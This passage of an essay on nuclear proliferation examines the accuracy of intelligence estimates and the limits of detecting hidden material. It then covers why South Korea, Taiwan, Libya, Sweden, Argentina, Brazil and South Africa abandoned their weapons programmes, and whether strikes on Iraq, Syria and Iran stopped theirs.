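That is true only if awareness includes general suspicion. American aircraft photographed Dimona, Israel's reactor, during construction, but the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* concludes that the CIA missed it and that other countries' agencies did worse. Iraq was under suspicion for more than ten years before anyone outside the country knew how much it had built. Syria's reactor, which became public two years after the National Academies wrote, was almost ready to run when Israel obtained photographs of it.

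Early discovery did not always prevent a state from building weapons. China, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all built them after their programmes were discovered. *Improving Role of Intel*, a study of such cases in the CIA's journal, concluded that a lack of timely intelligence was rarely the reason governments failed to act effectively against a programme.

### Too many alarms or too few?

Researchers who have checked intelligence agencies' estimates disagree about whether the agencies more often overestimate or underestimate nuclear programmes. Montgomery and Adam Mount compared US estimates with what is now known about sixteen of the twenty-five states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. The conference version of their study, *Misunderestimation* (2006), found that the United States overestimated programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right.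 Montgomery and Mount attribute this mainly to the influence of policy on analysis. Koch's 2010 magazine profile of Montgomery, *Weapons grade*, gives the number of overestimates as nine, which leaves seven countries for underestimates and correct estimates together.

Alex Bollfrass, a political scientist then at Harvard, found almost the reverse. He reported in Good Authority that American and British estimates during the Cold War were correct well over 90 per cent of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. He regards the false alarm over Iraq in 2003 as a major exception.

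Some of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. Montgomery and Mount gave one verdict per country, so a country with many good estimates and a few bad ones could count as a failure. Bollfrass counted individual estimates, many of which would have been fairly easy to get right. Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) also counted individual judgements, nearly 200 from 1957 to 1966, but only those about whether countries intended to build weapons. Close to 80 per cent of those that could be tested were correct. The early ones were very inaccurate, and Miller credits the later improvement to analysts learning from their mistakes.

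Whether a prediction counts as a success can also be a matter of judgement. In 1969 British intelligence predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability in the next five years. India's test came five years and four months later, so the prediction was correct, but a minister who had relied on it would still have been dissatisfied.

New evidence can also change a score. One of Montgomery's examples of exaggeration was the 2002 American claim that North Korea had a serious uranium enrichment programme. The claim looked doubtful when Koch wrote, but in November 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a modern plant with about 2,000 centrifuges. The claim may have overstated what existed in 2002, but it was much closer to the truth than it had seemed.

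Bollfrass found that stricter IAEA inspections tended to improve estimates of nuclear programmes, even though inspectors mostly checked declared sites. Estimates were less accurate for programmes that relied heavily on imports, perhaps because purchases reveal little about the work inside a country, as in Libya.

### What could stay hidden

The National Academies' 2005 study distinguished between hiding material that a state already has and secretly making more. Existing stocks are easier to hide, particularly in countries with large arsenals, because nobody knows exactly how much those countries produced.

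The study illustrates this with a state that has 100 tons of material, which inspectors can estimate to within 2 tons either way. The state might seem able to hide 2 tons safely, but the inspectors' estimate could happen to come out high. If the state hid 2 tons, it would have about a 50 per cent chance of being caught. If it hid only 0.4 tons, a fifth of the uncertainty, it would have a 94 per cent chance of escaping notice. By this reasoning, the study judged that accounting alone would probably not reveal the following hidden stocks:

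| Country | Weapons' worth of material |
|---|---|
| Russia, United States | Several hundred |
| Britain, France, China | One or two dozen |
| India, Israel, Pakistan | One or two at most |

These estimates date from 2005, and several of the arsenals have grown since. They also leave out spies, informants and the possibility that inspectors might notice forged records, so the true chance of discovery would be higher.

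South Africa shows how much cooperation inspectors need to get a more accurate result. After it admitted in 1993 that it had built bombs, it gave inspectors its production records and let them interview its staff. The inspectors reconstructed the enrichment plant's output day by day, and their total was within 25 kg, or about 5 per cent, of South Africa's declaration. That was a very good result for a small programme with a cooperative government, but 25 kg is about one significant quantity.

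New production is harder to hide. According to the study, concealing a plutonium reactor was practically impossible, and a complete secret weapons programme would very likely be detected early. Its own figures suggest that a centrifuge plant would be easier to hide. A plant making ten significant quantities of highly enriched uranium a year would need about 10,000 machines, but they would fit into 10,000 square metres and use no more power than many large commercial buildings. A plant making one bomb's worth a year could be roughly a tenth of that size.

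Sampling the air across a region would be much more useful for detecting plutonium production than uranium enrichment. Reprocessing releases krypton-85, which is very difficult to trap, and a detector might pick it up more than 100 km away. An IAEA study estimated that 26 stations would probably be enough to find a secret reprocessing plant in the parts of the Middle East where one could operate. A centrifuge plant might release less than a gram of enriched uranium in a year, and the same 26 stations would cover only a tiny fraction of the area.

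Sixteen years later, the National Academies' 2021 report still described regional sampling as expensive and politically difficult. Countries may refuse access, or worry that the samples will reveal things about their neighbours. The report also warned that inspectors visited small research reactors less often, although such a reactor might be enough for a state that wanted only one or two weapons.

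All these judgements rest on programmes that somebody found. A programme that stayed secret and then ended is missing from the table and from every calculation of how often the agencies were right. Nobody knows how many such programmes there were. Baker gives reasons to think that few successful programmes remain hidden. A state that wants a bomb to deter its enemies gains little if they never hear of it, and a new government may reveal what an old one concealed, as South Africa's did. These reasons apply less well to a small research effort that a government dropped after a year or two and did not want to discuss.

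## Why did states abandon their programmes?

Twenty-one states considered acquiring nuclear weapons but never did, and South Africa built them and then gave them up. Scholars have credited pressure from allies, fear of sanctions, domestic politics and a growing belief that respectable countries do without the bomb. Most governments felt several of these influences at once, so scholars have to test the explanations against the details of particular decisions. South Korea, Taiwan and Libya stopped under outside pressure, while Sweden, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil stopped largely for their own reasons.

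### South Korea's French contract

President Park Chung-hee wanted nuclear weapons because he doubted that the United States would keep defending South Korea. In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops there. Park had already seen the Americans respond cautiously to crises with North Korea in 1968 and 1969 (Burr 2017, *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*). Nixon then opened relations with China without consulting Park.

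Park's weapons programme, Project 890, worked mostly on missiles. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) draws on a 1978 CIA report that counted more than 250 people working on missiles and about fifty on the warhead. The warhead group quarrelled and apparently made little progress. Nobody wrote a study of whether South Korea would be better off with nuclear weapons.

South Korea also had no plutonium. It approached American and Japanese companies for reprocessing technology in January 1972, met American opposition, and turned to France that May. In April 1975 it signed a contract with a French company for a reprocessing plant (Choi and Lee 2024, *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*).

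South Korea's attempts to buy nuclear technology abroad exposed its weapons programme. In July 1974 the US embassy reported a "visceral feeling" that most senior defence planners wanted the ability to make nuclear weapons, and in November a French diplomat confirmed that France was negotiating to sell South Korea a reprocessing plant. By January 1975 US intelligence had concluded that South Korea could have nuclear weapons, and missiles to carry them, within ten years. IAEA inspectors played no part in the discovery because the plant had not yet been built.

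South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975. It promised that the IAEA would inspect the plant and said that Americans could inspect it too. This did not satisfy US officials. One of them, Myron Kratzer, told a South Korean visitor that he was worried less about whether safeguards would work than about having a "plutonium facility physically present" in the country. When the South Korean ambassador argued that the plant was too small to matter, the deputy secretary of state replied that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year, or two and a half significant quantities. The ambassador admitted that this was "devastating".

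The US ambassador in Seoul asked the government to cancel the contract and warned that the deal was endangering an American loan for a nuclear power station. Ministers refused in September 1975 and again later that autumn. They complained that Japan was buying a much larger plant from France without American objections. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, held back its own nuclear agreement in support of the United States.

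South Korea cancelled the plant purchase in January 1976. Burr credits the three allies' combined diplomacy. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* records that Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, agreed with his Canadian counterpart that they had struck a "knockout blow". Choi and Lee put more weight on France. President Giscard d'Estaing wanted American help with missiles and computers, so he kept delaying approval of the plant, and South Korea gave up when it realised he would not deliver. The US government had therefore used its influence on the seller as well as the buyer. Canada may also deserve more credit than it usually gets. Jang's *Bringing Seoul into the Non-Proliferation Regime* finds that Canadian pressure did more than American pressure to get South Korea to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

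Project 890 went on for most of another year after Kissinger's "knockout blow". Park suspended it in December 1976, after American officials had told his government that the project threatened the alliance. The United States had also given him reasons to trust the alliance. When North Korean soldiers killed two Americans at the border that August, it sent warships and flew bombers near North Korea, a bigger response than Park had expected. The CIA thought the poor work of Park's scientists had also made the project easier to give up.

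South Korea resumed missile work in 1977, after President Carter ordered the withdrawal of American nuclear weapons and another division of troops. But in June 1978 the CIA found no evidence of weapons design, enrichment or reprocessing. According to *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Han, 2020), Park's successor closed the weapons and missile institutes in 1982.

No inspector witnessed the end of Project 890. The IAEA checked South Korea's declared material, and US intelligence watched for undeclared nuclear work. In 2004 South Korea admitted to two experiments it had not reported to the agency. Its scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000, but neither experiment came close to producing a weapon.

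### Taiwan's repeated promises

China's first nuclear test in 1964 alarmed the government of Taiwan, which had lost the mainland to the Communists fifteen years before. In 1966 it started a secret nuclear project. According to Cheung, in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, it wanted to be able to make weapons quickly if it needed them, without building a stockpile that the United States might discover. Taiwan bought a research reactor from Canada, the same model that India used to make plutonium for its 1974 test. In 1972 US intelligence calculated that the reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year, though Taiwan would still have to separate it from the used fuel.

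In 1973, American officials warned Taiwan against buying a reprocessing plant, and Taiwan's foreign minister assured them that his government had "definitely dropped" the idea. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) contains diplomatic cables from the next few years, in which the Taiwanese made repeated promises and the Americans kept finding reasons to doubt them.

In the summer of 1976, US embassies heard that Taiwan was again negotiating for reprocessing technology. The head of IAEA safeguards, Rudolf Rometsch, also saw things at Taiwan's nuclear research institute that worried him. The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016) states that the IAEA had discovered attempts to make weapons-grade plutonium and enrich uranium. In the cables, however, Rometsch thought that reprocessing could eventually take place at a pilot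 plant but did not claim that it had started.

In September 1976 Taiwan promised to end all activities related to reprocessing. By January 1977 the Americans had learned that its nuclear research institute was in touch with a Dutch company about reprocessing. A visiting team of US experts told the institute's leaders that Washington now took a stricter view of such research, and the leaders "sat in deep silence for several minutes". Soon afterwards an official, most likely an IAEA inspector, reported that the reactor's fuel pond had an exit the safeguards did not cover. Someone could have removed used fuel through it undetected, although nobody found evidence that this had happened.

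The Carter administration then demanded that Taiwan stop the reactor, give up enrichment and reprocessing, and hand its plutonium to the United States. The premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, gave in that April. In 1978 another American team suspected secret enrichment work at a military institute. Chiang, by then president, complained angrily that the United States treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but he gave a written assurance that Taiwan had no intention of developing nuclear weapons.

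Taiwan tried again in the 1980s. This time the CIA had an agent inside the programme, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi. He was the research institute's deputy director and had led work on computer codes for simulating nuclear explosions. From 1984 he met a CIA officer every few months in Taipei and photographed sensitive documents. Some Taiwanese still consider Chang a traitor, but he told Cheung that he had feared a war with China, whose leader had threatened to use force if Taiwan got the bomb.

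In January 1988 the CIA took Chang and his family to the United States. Chiang Ching-kuo died the same month, and the Reagan administration used Chang's evidence to press Chiang's successor, Lee Teng-hui. American officials visited the institute and found a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material, in violation of Taiwan's earlier promises. By March, Taiwan had stopped building a secret plutonium plant and shut down the reactor, while still denying that it had ever wanted nuclear weapons, according to a New York Times story summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). American specialists dismantled the plant and supervised the removal of the reactor's used fuel and the heavy water it needed to run.

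Cheung cites specialists who believe Taiwan's programme was nearly complete, but Burr writes that Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium. Both could be right, since the programme was meant to keep Taiwan ready to build a bomb without building one.

The United States could not have stopped Taiwan's programme without monitoring. Taiwan had already made promises under American pressure in 1973, 1976, 1977 and 1978, and each time the US government had a reason to come back only because an embassy, an inspector or an agent had noticed something. Earlier restrictions also left Taiwan with less to build on, because after 1977 the United States had made it dismantle its plutonium facilities and return US-supplied plutonium. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* calls such constraints essential to stopping the second attempt.

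### Libya's bargain

Muammar Gaddafi began looking for a bomb soon after he seized power in 1969. He wanted to match Israel and lead the Arab world, and after American aircraft bombed Libya in 1986 he had reason to fear the United States as well. He tried to buy a weapon from China, which refused, and later bought blueprints and centrifuge parts from A. Q. Khan. By 2003 Libya had not enriched any significant amount of uranium.

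Sanctions had meanwhile damaged Libya's economy. The United Nations imposed sanctions in 1992 because Libya would not hand over two men suspected of blowing up an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. It suspended them in 1999, when Libya surrendered the suspects. The United States kept its own sanctions, and its officials indicated that Libya's weapons programmes were now an obstacle to better relations.

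In March 2003, as American and British troops prepared to invade Iraq, Gaddafi's representatives approached British intelligence and offered to discuss Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Months of secret talks followed. The seizure of the *BBC China* in October showed the Libyans how much the other side knew, and on 19 December Libya announced that it would give up both programmes.

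Gaddafi had wanted to end his isolation for years before he gave up his weapons programme, and Libyan officials had offered to discuss their weapons with the Clinton administration in 1999, when nobody was threatening to invade. Supporters of the Iraq war credited the invasion with his decision, and the timing gives their view some support. The war probably made the matter more urgent, and the captured centrifuge parts made it hard for him to keep a secret programme in reserve.

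American and British experts flew the weapon designs and the most sensitive equipment to the United States in early 2004. IAEA inspectors visited the sites, interviewed scientists and compared Libya's account with what they were learning elsewhere about the Khan network. By 2008 they were satisfied enough to return to routine inspections. Intelligence strengthened the American and British position in the talks, though it did not make Gaddafi open them. Verification was essential to the bargain, since the United States would hardly have lifted sanctions on Gaddafi's word alone.

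### Sweden changes its mind

Sweden was neutral, rich and close to the Soviet Union, and after 1945 its defence research institute began to study how to build nuclear weapons. The commander of the armed forces publicly called for them in 1954. The government planned reactors that would run on Swedish uranium and could supply both electricity and plutonium. Sweden did much of the design research, but it never produced enough plutonium for a bomb.

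Opposition came first from inside the governing Social Democratic Party, particularly its women's organisation. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, had leaned towards building a bomb, but his party was so divided that he put off the decision around 1960. In the meantime, scientists could continue researching how to protect the country from nuclear attack. The compromise suited both sides, as much of that research was also useful for designing a weapon.

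Senior Swedish officers then lost enthusiasm for a bomb. It would have taken money from aircraft and ships, and a small arsenal might have attracted a Soviet attack. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ended the remaining weapons research over the next few years.

The United States had some influence on Sweden's decision. It discouraged a Swedish bomb and offered reactor technology and enriched uranium for peaceful use, which made Sweden's own reactors look expensive. Swedish planners also suspected that the Americans would help them in a war with the Soviet Union. But American officials made no threat comparable to the ones they later made to South Korea.

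Monitoring played no part in Sweden's decision to abandon its programme. The research was openly debated in Swedish politics, although its details were secret, so other governments did not need inspectors to learn of Sweden's interest. The IAEA began full safeguards after Sweden had decided. Decades later, the Swedish nuclear inspectorate commissioned a history of the programme, which helped the IAEA understand Sweden's past work.

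### Argentina and Brazil open their plants

Argentina and Brazil competed for influence in South America, and military governments in both countries saw nuclear technology as a source of prestige and independence. Both stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered unfair. Argentina secretly built an enrichment plant and announced it in 1983. Brazil's armed forces ran a secret programme alongside the civilian one, and Brazil announced in 1987 that it had also enriched uranium.

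It is uncertain how much of a weapons programme Argentina and Brazil had to abandon. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan 1996) describes active programmes in both countries that could eventually have produced weapons, but Hymans left Argentina off his list of weapons projects. The evidence is stronger for Brazil, where President Fernando Collor publicly closed a deep shaft at an air force base in 1990. Many people took the shaft to be a nuclear test site.

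Argentina and Brazil began to cooperate on nuclear energy in 1980, while generals still ruled both countries. Cooperation went much further after civilians took over, in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. The presidents invited each other to see their enrichment plants. In 1990 they jointly renounced nuclear weapons, and in 1991 they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

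ABACC sends Brazilians to inspect Argentine plants and Argentines to inspect Brazilian ones. The inspectors come from their own countries' nuclear industries, so they know what to look for, and they have a strong interest in finding any violations. A further agreement brought in the IAEA, so that other countries did not have to rely on the two neighbours' assurances about each other. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

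Politicians in Argentina and Brazil had decided to cooperate before any inspector started work. But the visits of the 1980s came before the joint renunciation and probably made it easier, because officers in each country could less easily point to secret work in the other. Fetter argues in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (1996) that verification can never replace good relations between countries but can consolidate the trust between them. ABACC did this for Argentina and Brazil.

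### South Africa dismantles six bombs

President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in March 1993 that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and destroyed them. He explained that the government had feared Soviet expansion in southern Africa, especially after Cuban troops arrived in Angola in 1975, and could not expect help from abroad. It had planned to keep its bombs secret unless Soviet-backed forces threatened the country. It would then reveal them, and if necessary test one over the ocean, hoping to frighten the United States into intervening.

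Sagan points out that the dates do not fit this explanation well. South Africa's atomic energy board began its research in 1971 with the approval of the minister of mines. Scientists tested a scale model without nuclear material in May 1974, and the prime minister approved a few explosive devices and a test site later that year. All this happened before the Cubans arrived. South African scientists said that the explosives were originally for mining, and Sagan believes them. The first device was too big for an aircraft to carry, and officials said that nobody had consulted the armed forces about the design.

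De Klerk gave three reasons for disarming: a ceasefire in Angola, an agreement on independence for neighbouring Namibia, and the end of the Cold War. But Sagan points out that de Klerk asked for a report on dismantling the bombs as soon as he became president in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell. Sagan suspects that the government was really worried about who would inherit the weapons, since white rule was ending and the African National Congress was likely to take power.

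His best evidence is that the government then took the weapons apart before any inspectors came, and burned the designs and the records of its decisions before telling the world. The head of the country's atomic energy corporation later said that the state of the internal political transformation had been a reason not to announce the programme earlier. But a government might also burn bomb designs to keep them from spreading. And the agreement on Namibia dated from 1988, so the threat on the border had begun to shrink before de Klerk took office. Both motives were probably at work, and the burning of the documents doesn't show which was stronger.

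Other governments had known about the test site since 1977, but they did not know that South Africa had six finished weapons, and their monitoring did not bring about the decision to disarm. Inspectors arrived after South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, when it had already made that decision. They began to investigate the weapons programme after de Klerk's speech, and the government had kept the production records they needed. Their work reassured other countries, and in 1996 Fetter wrote that the international community considered South Africa completely disarmed.

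### Threats and protectors

Sagan proposes three models of why governments build or give up nuclear weapons. In his security model, they want a bomb when they face a serious military threat and have no ally they trust to deal with it, and they lose interest when the threat fades. South Korea and Taiwan fit this model well. Park's doubts about American protection came before his programme, and stronger protection helped end it.

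Sagan complains that scholars apply the model too easily. When a government builds a bomb, they assume a threat caused it and look back for one, and when a government stops, they assume a threat went away. Leaders encourage this by claiming that they acted in the national interest. Argentina and Brazil had not fought each other since 1828, so the lack of a threat between them cannot explain why they changed course in the 1980s. Argentina had also lost the 1982 Falklands War to Britain, a nuclear power, which should have made a bomb more attractive.

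In a 2015 study of West Germany, the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy described "alliance coercion", in which a powerful state threatens to withdraw its protection unless its ally gives up nuclear weapons, and promises continued protection if it does. The threat works best on an ally that depends heavily on the protector and has no other source of protection.

South Korea and Taiwan both match this description. Yet the method is risky, because fear of losing American protection made them want a bomb in the first place. Two of Kissinger's staff warned him in 1975 that stopping the French plant would not remove South Korea's basic reasons for wanting weapons. A threat to leave, without reassurance, could have strengthened those reasons. The theory also explains little about countries outside American alliances. When the United States cut off nuclear cooperation with South Africa in 1976, it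 lost what influence it had and the programme continued.

### Sanctions that nobody sees working

Governments have often imposed sanctions on states for pursuing nuclear weapons, and those states have usually carried on. Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that this record is misleading because it leaves out states that never started a programme for fear of sanctions.

Suppose ten governments are thinking about building a bomb. Eight depend on American trade, loans or military aid, so they drop the idea under the threat of sanctions. The other two are isolated and have little to lose. They go ahead, and continue after the United States imposes sanctions. Anyone who counts only the sanctions imposed will conclude that they failed both times, and will miss the eight cases in which the threat worked.

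Miller dates the deterrent effect of sanctions to the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that cut off aid or nuclear exports to countries that broke non-proliferation rules. Before then, a government could reasonably hope that the United States would not punish it. He found that states dependent on the United States became less likely to start weapons programmes afterwards, while isolated states kept starting them. Robichaud similarly judged in Asterisk that sanctions have a mixed record in hard cases, but that the prospect of them has deterred other states.

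The argument is persuasive but hard to confirm, because a country that never starts a programme leaves little evidence of why. Some of the states Miller counts as deterred may not have wanted a bomb. Our six cases are a poor test, since nearly all of these governments had started their programmes before the American laws existed. South Korea had started early and gave in when its loans were at risk, which fits his argument. Taiwan fits less well, because it depended on the United States as much as any country and still resumed secret work in the 1980s, perhaps hoping that a few preparations would be too little to bring punishment.

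The UN sanctions on Libya were about terrorism, and Gaddafi offered to give up his weapons programme partly in exchange for relief from penalties that had begun for other reasons. Libya is therefore less clearly a rare success for sanctions against an existing programme than it seems.

### Bankers, generals and scientists

In Sagan's domestic politics model, nuclear weapons serve the interests of particular people, such as scientists who want interesting work, officers who want larger budgets or politicians who want votes. These people may exaggerate foreign threats to get what they want. A programme can end when its supporters lose influence, whether or not the country has become safer.

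Etel Solingen, another political scientist, argues that leaders who rely on exporters, banks and foreign investors tend to avoid nuclear weapons, because a bomb programme would waste money and frighten their trading partners. Leaders who rely on protected industries, the armed forces and state enterprises would lose less by pursuing one. Her best examples are Argentina and Brazil, where new civilian governments wanted access to world markets and the nuclear programmes had mostly benefited military officers and atomic officials.

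Solingen's explanation fits the direction of change in South America better than its timing. The generals had already begun to cooperate in 1980, and Brazil's secret programme continued for several years under a civilian president. In Libya, the officials who wanted foreign investment, including one of Gaddafi's sons, favoured giving up the weapons, as she would expect.

South Korea and Taiwan are harder for her theory to explain. Both were building their economies on exports in the 1970s, yet Park and Chiang still wanted nuclear weapons. In Choi and Lee's summary, her answer is that both governments stopped because the security they would gain was not worth the risk to their access to American-led markets. That seems right about why they stopped, but it makes her theory hard to tell apart from Miller's, because the two countries' dependence on trade gave the United States something to threaten.

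### What a respectable country does

In Sagan's norms model, governments want things because other modern countries have them. He notes that poor countries have set up unprofitable national airlines because their leaders thought a proper state should have one. Nuclear weapons can have the same appeal, but once most countries have renounced them, doing so can become the mark of a respectable state.

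Maria Rost Rublee developed this argument in a 2009 book, using ideas from social psychology. She distinguishes leaders who become convinced that nuclear weapons are wrong or useless from leaders who still want them but conform to avoid international disapproval. A government that has only conformed might change course if the treaty weakened, while one that has been persuaded probably would not.

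Sweden, one of her cases, supports her argument. In the early 1950s many Swedish politicians saw nuclear weapons as a natural addition to a modern army, and by the late 1960s Sweden was campaigning for disarmament. But the debate began more than ten years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused it, and cost and the hope of American help also gave Sweden reasons not to build a weapon. Norms are also difficult to separate from power. Sagan argues that the treaty's rules could not have been created without the strongest states, which supported them for selfish reasons and were later constrained by them.

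No single explanation covers all six cases. Pressure from a protector best explains why South Korea and Taiwan stopped, though in Taiwan it worked only while someone kept checking. It explains almost nothing about South Africa, where the decisive change was in who would govern. The cases also come from the minority of states whose programmes became serious or notorious enough to be well documented. Norms and the fear of sanctions may have mattered more in the countries that dropped the idea early, but historians know much less about them.

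### What happened to Gaddafi

For several years American officials held Libya up as an example to Iran and North Korea. Then in 2011 Libyans rebelled against Gaddafi, and NATO aircraft attacked his forces. Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said the disarmament deal had been a trick to make Libya easier to invade. Rebels later captured and killed Gaddafi, and many people who think disarmament is dangerous have since cited his death.

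Gaddafi had no working deterrent to give up. If he had refused the bargain, he would probably have faced continued sanctions, and perhaps an attack, long before he had a bomb. But NATO might not have intervened in 2011 if it had thought Libya might have some enriched uranium hidden.

The weakness of Libya's programme may not matter much to other governments. They saw the United States and Britain welcome Gaddafi back without formally guaranteeing his safety, then help to overthrow him less than eight years later. In 2018 the US national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed the Libyan agreement as a model for disarming North Korea. North Korea responded by threatening to cancel a planned summit with President Trump.

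## Does bombing nuclear facilities stop a programme?

Libya gave up its programme without anyone bombing its nuclear sites. Elsewhere, governments that feared a rival would build a bomb have attacked its nuclear facilities. Israel struck Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, the United States led a much larger air war against Iraq in 1991, and Israel and the United States have both attacked Iran since June 2025.

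Bombs can wreck a reactor or a centrifuge hall, but they do much less damage to scientists' knowledge. Bombing may also make a government more determined to get a weapon, and it can drive out the inspectors who track the country's nuclear material.

### The raid on Osirak

Iraq bought a research reactor from France in the mid-1970s and installed it at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The French called it Osirak. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, but Israel believed the reactor was for making plutonium. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it had started running. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid.

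Specialists still argue about whether Osirak could have supplied a bomb. Iraq might have taken the highly enriched fuel, but France had delivered only about half a "significant quantity", the IAEA's term for roughly the amount needed to make one bomb. Iraq could also have put natural uranium around the reactor's core to turn some of it into plutonium. Roger Richter, an American inspector who resigned from the IAEA after the raid, told the US Senate that Iraq could have hidden this by removing the uranium before each inspection. The Harvard physicist Richard Wilson, who examined the damaged reactor in 1982, thought it badly suited to making plutonium. French technicians were also due to work there for years, so Iraq would have had to deceive them as well as the inspectors.

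Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who has studied why Iraq and Libya failed to build nuclear weapons, argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid set off Iraq's weapons programme. In her account, Iraq had previously been drifting towards the ability to make a weapon, without a dedicated effort or firm support from its leaders. A few months after the raid, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention, who then led a secret programme. The political scientist Dan Reiter cites an estimate that the nuclear workforce grew from 400 to 7,000.

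Other scholars think Saddam already wanted nuclear weapons before the raid. Hal Brands and David Palkki, who studied captured Iraqi recordings and documents, found him talking in the late 1970s about an Arab bomb that would deter Israel from using its nuclear weapons while Arab armies retook lost territory. If he already had that plan, the raid took away a possible source of plutonium and forced him onto a slower route. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, sent the Israeli air force's former commander a satellite photograph of the ruined reactor and thanked him for making the American job easier.

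Both accounts can be largely right. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the raid left Iraq with a harder and longer technical route to a bomb, and a leader can want a bomb for years without funding a serious attempt to build one. Saddam began funding a serious attempt after 1981. The programme was badly run, as Hymans describes, and ten years later it still had not produced enough material for a weapon. The raid probably delayed an Iraqi plutonium bomb, if Iraq could have made one at Osirak at all, but Iraq replaced the reactor with a bigger effort that was much harder to detect.

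### Inspectors in the wrong buildings

The new programme concentrated on enriching uranium, mostly with large magnets. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and then dropped it as too expensive, so few people were looking for it. IAEA inspectors kept visiting Tuwaitha, usually twice a year, and found the declared fuel in place. Meanwhile Iraqi scientists did some of the secret work in other buildings of the same complex.

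After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, ordered his scientists to take a short cut by making a single weapon from the declared research fuel between two inspections. Inspectors checked the fuel that November and found nothing missing. The war began in January, before Iraq had extracted any of the uranium.

American planners started the Gulf War air campaign with two Iraqi nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later found more than twenty, according to the *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, a study that the US Air Force commissioned. The survey concluded that the bombing had only inconvenienced Iraq's plans for a weapon.

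Inspectors did most of the dismantling of Iraq's nuclear programme. The ceasefire terms obliged Iraq to declare its weapons programmes and let the IAEA and a UN special commission eliminate them. Iraq hid equipment at first. In June 1991 Iraqi guards fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying enrichment magnets away. That September, inspectors found documents about the weapons programme and refused to hand them back, so Iraq held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days. By early 1994 the IAEA had destroyed the main plants and sent the last of the highly enriched fuel to Russia.

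Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and stayed away for almost four years. In October 2002 most US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. They relied heavily on its purchase of aluminium tubes, which centrifuge experts at the US Energy Department thought were probably for rockets. The inspectors returned that November, and by March 2003 they had found no sign of a revival. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. American investigators who then searched the country concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and had not restarted it.

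Analysts who had missed so much before 1991 were more ready to assume the worst. They had also formed their view during four years without inspections. Inspectors later supplied better evidence, but too late to change the decision.

### A reactor by the Euphrates

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the desert of eastern Syria. US officials announced the following April that it had been a reactor for making plutonium, built with North Korean help. Israel had first asked President Bush to bomb it. He declined, partly because his intelligence agencies, though confident it was a reactor, had found no plant to separate the plutonium and no work on a weapon. Israel did not publicly admit the raid until 2018, and its silence made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate.

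Syria said the building had been an ordinary military site. It cleared away the ruins, put up another building and let inspectors visit once, in June 2008. They found particles of processed natural uranium. Syria blamed these on Israeli missiles, but the IAEA thought that unlikely. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

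Syria apparently never rebuilt the reactor, so this is the raid most likely to have stopped a programme. But Syria might not have got much further even without the raid, because it had depended on foreign builders and was fighting a civil war from 2011. Inspectors also never found the fuel, which for a reactor of that size would have been about 50 tonnes of uranium. In 2025, after Assad had fallen, the IAEA reported uranium particles at one of three other places that it suspected were connected to the reactor.

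Osirak and the Syrian reactor were each in a single large building and had not started running when they were bombed. An attacker could therefore destroy them before they made any plutonium, and without spreading much radioactivity. Centrifuges are harder to eliminate by bombing, because a country that makes its own can install them in several places and replace the ones it loses.

### Iran before the bombing

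Iran stopped its organised weapons research long before anyone bombed its nuclear sites. A US intelligence estimate published in December 2007 judged that Iran had halted the work in late 2003, the year after the Natanz enrichment plant was exposed, mainly because of international pressure. The IAEA found in 2015 that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and had done some less organised work afterwards, but the agency had no credible sign of weapons work after 2009. Iran denies that it has ever sought nuclear weapons. Its enrichment programme, which it describes as civilian, resumed after a pause.

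Other governments tried to slow the enrichment with sabotage. In 2009 and 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet changed the speed of centrifuges at Natanz while showing the operators normal readings. Most specialists attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it. Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges, but its output of enriched uranium rose during 2010. Outsiders could make these estimates because IAEA inspectors were still counting the centrifuges and checking the uranium.

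Sabotage could also provoke Iran to go further. In April 2021 an explosion cut off the power at Natanz, and Iran blamed Israel. Within a week Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, higher than it ever had before.

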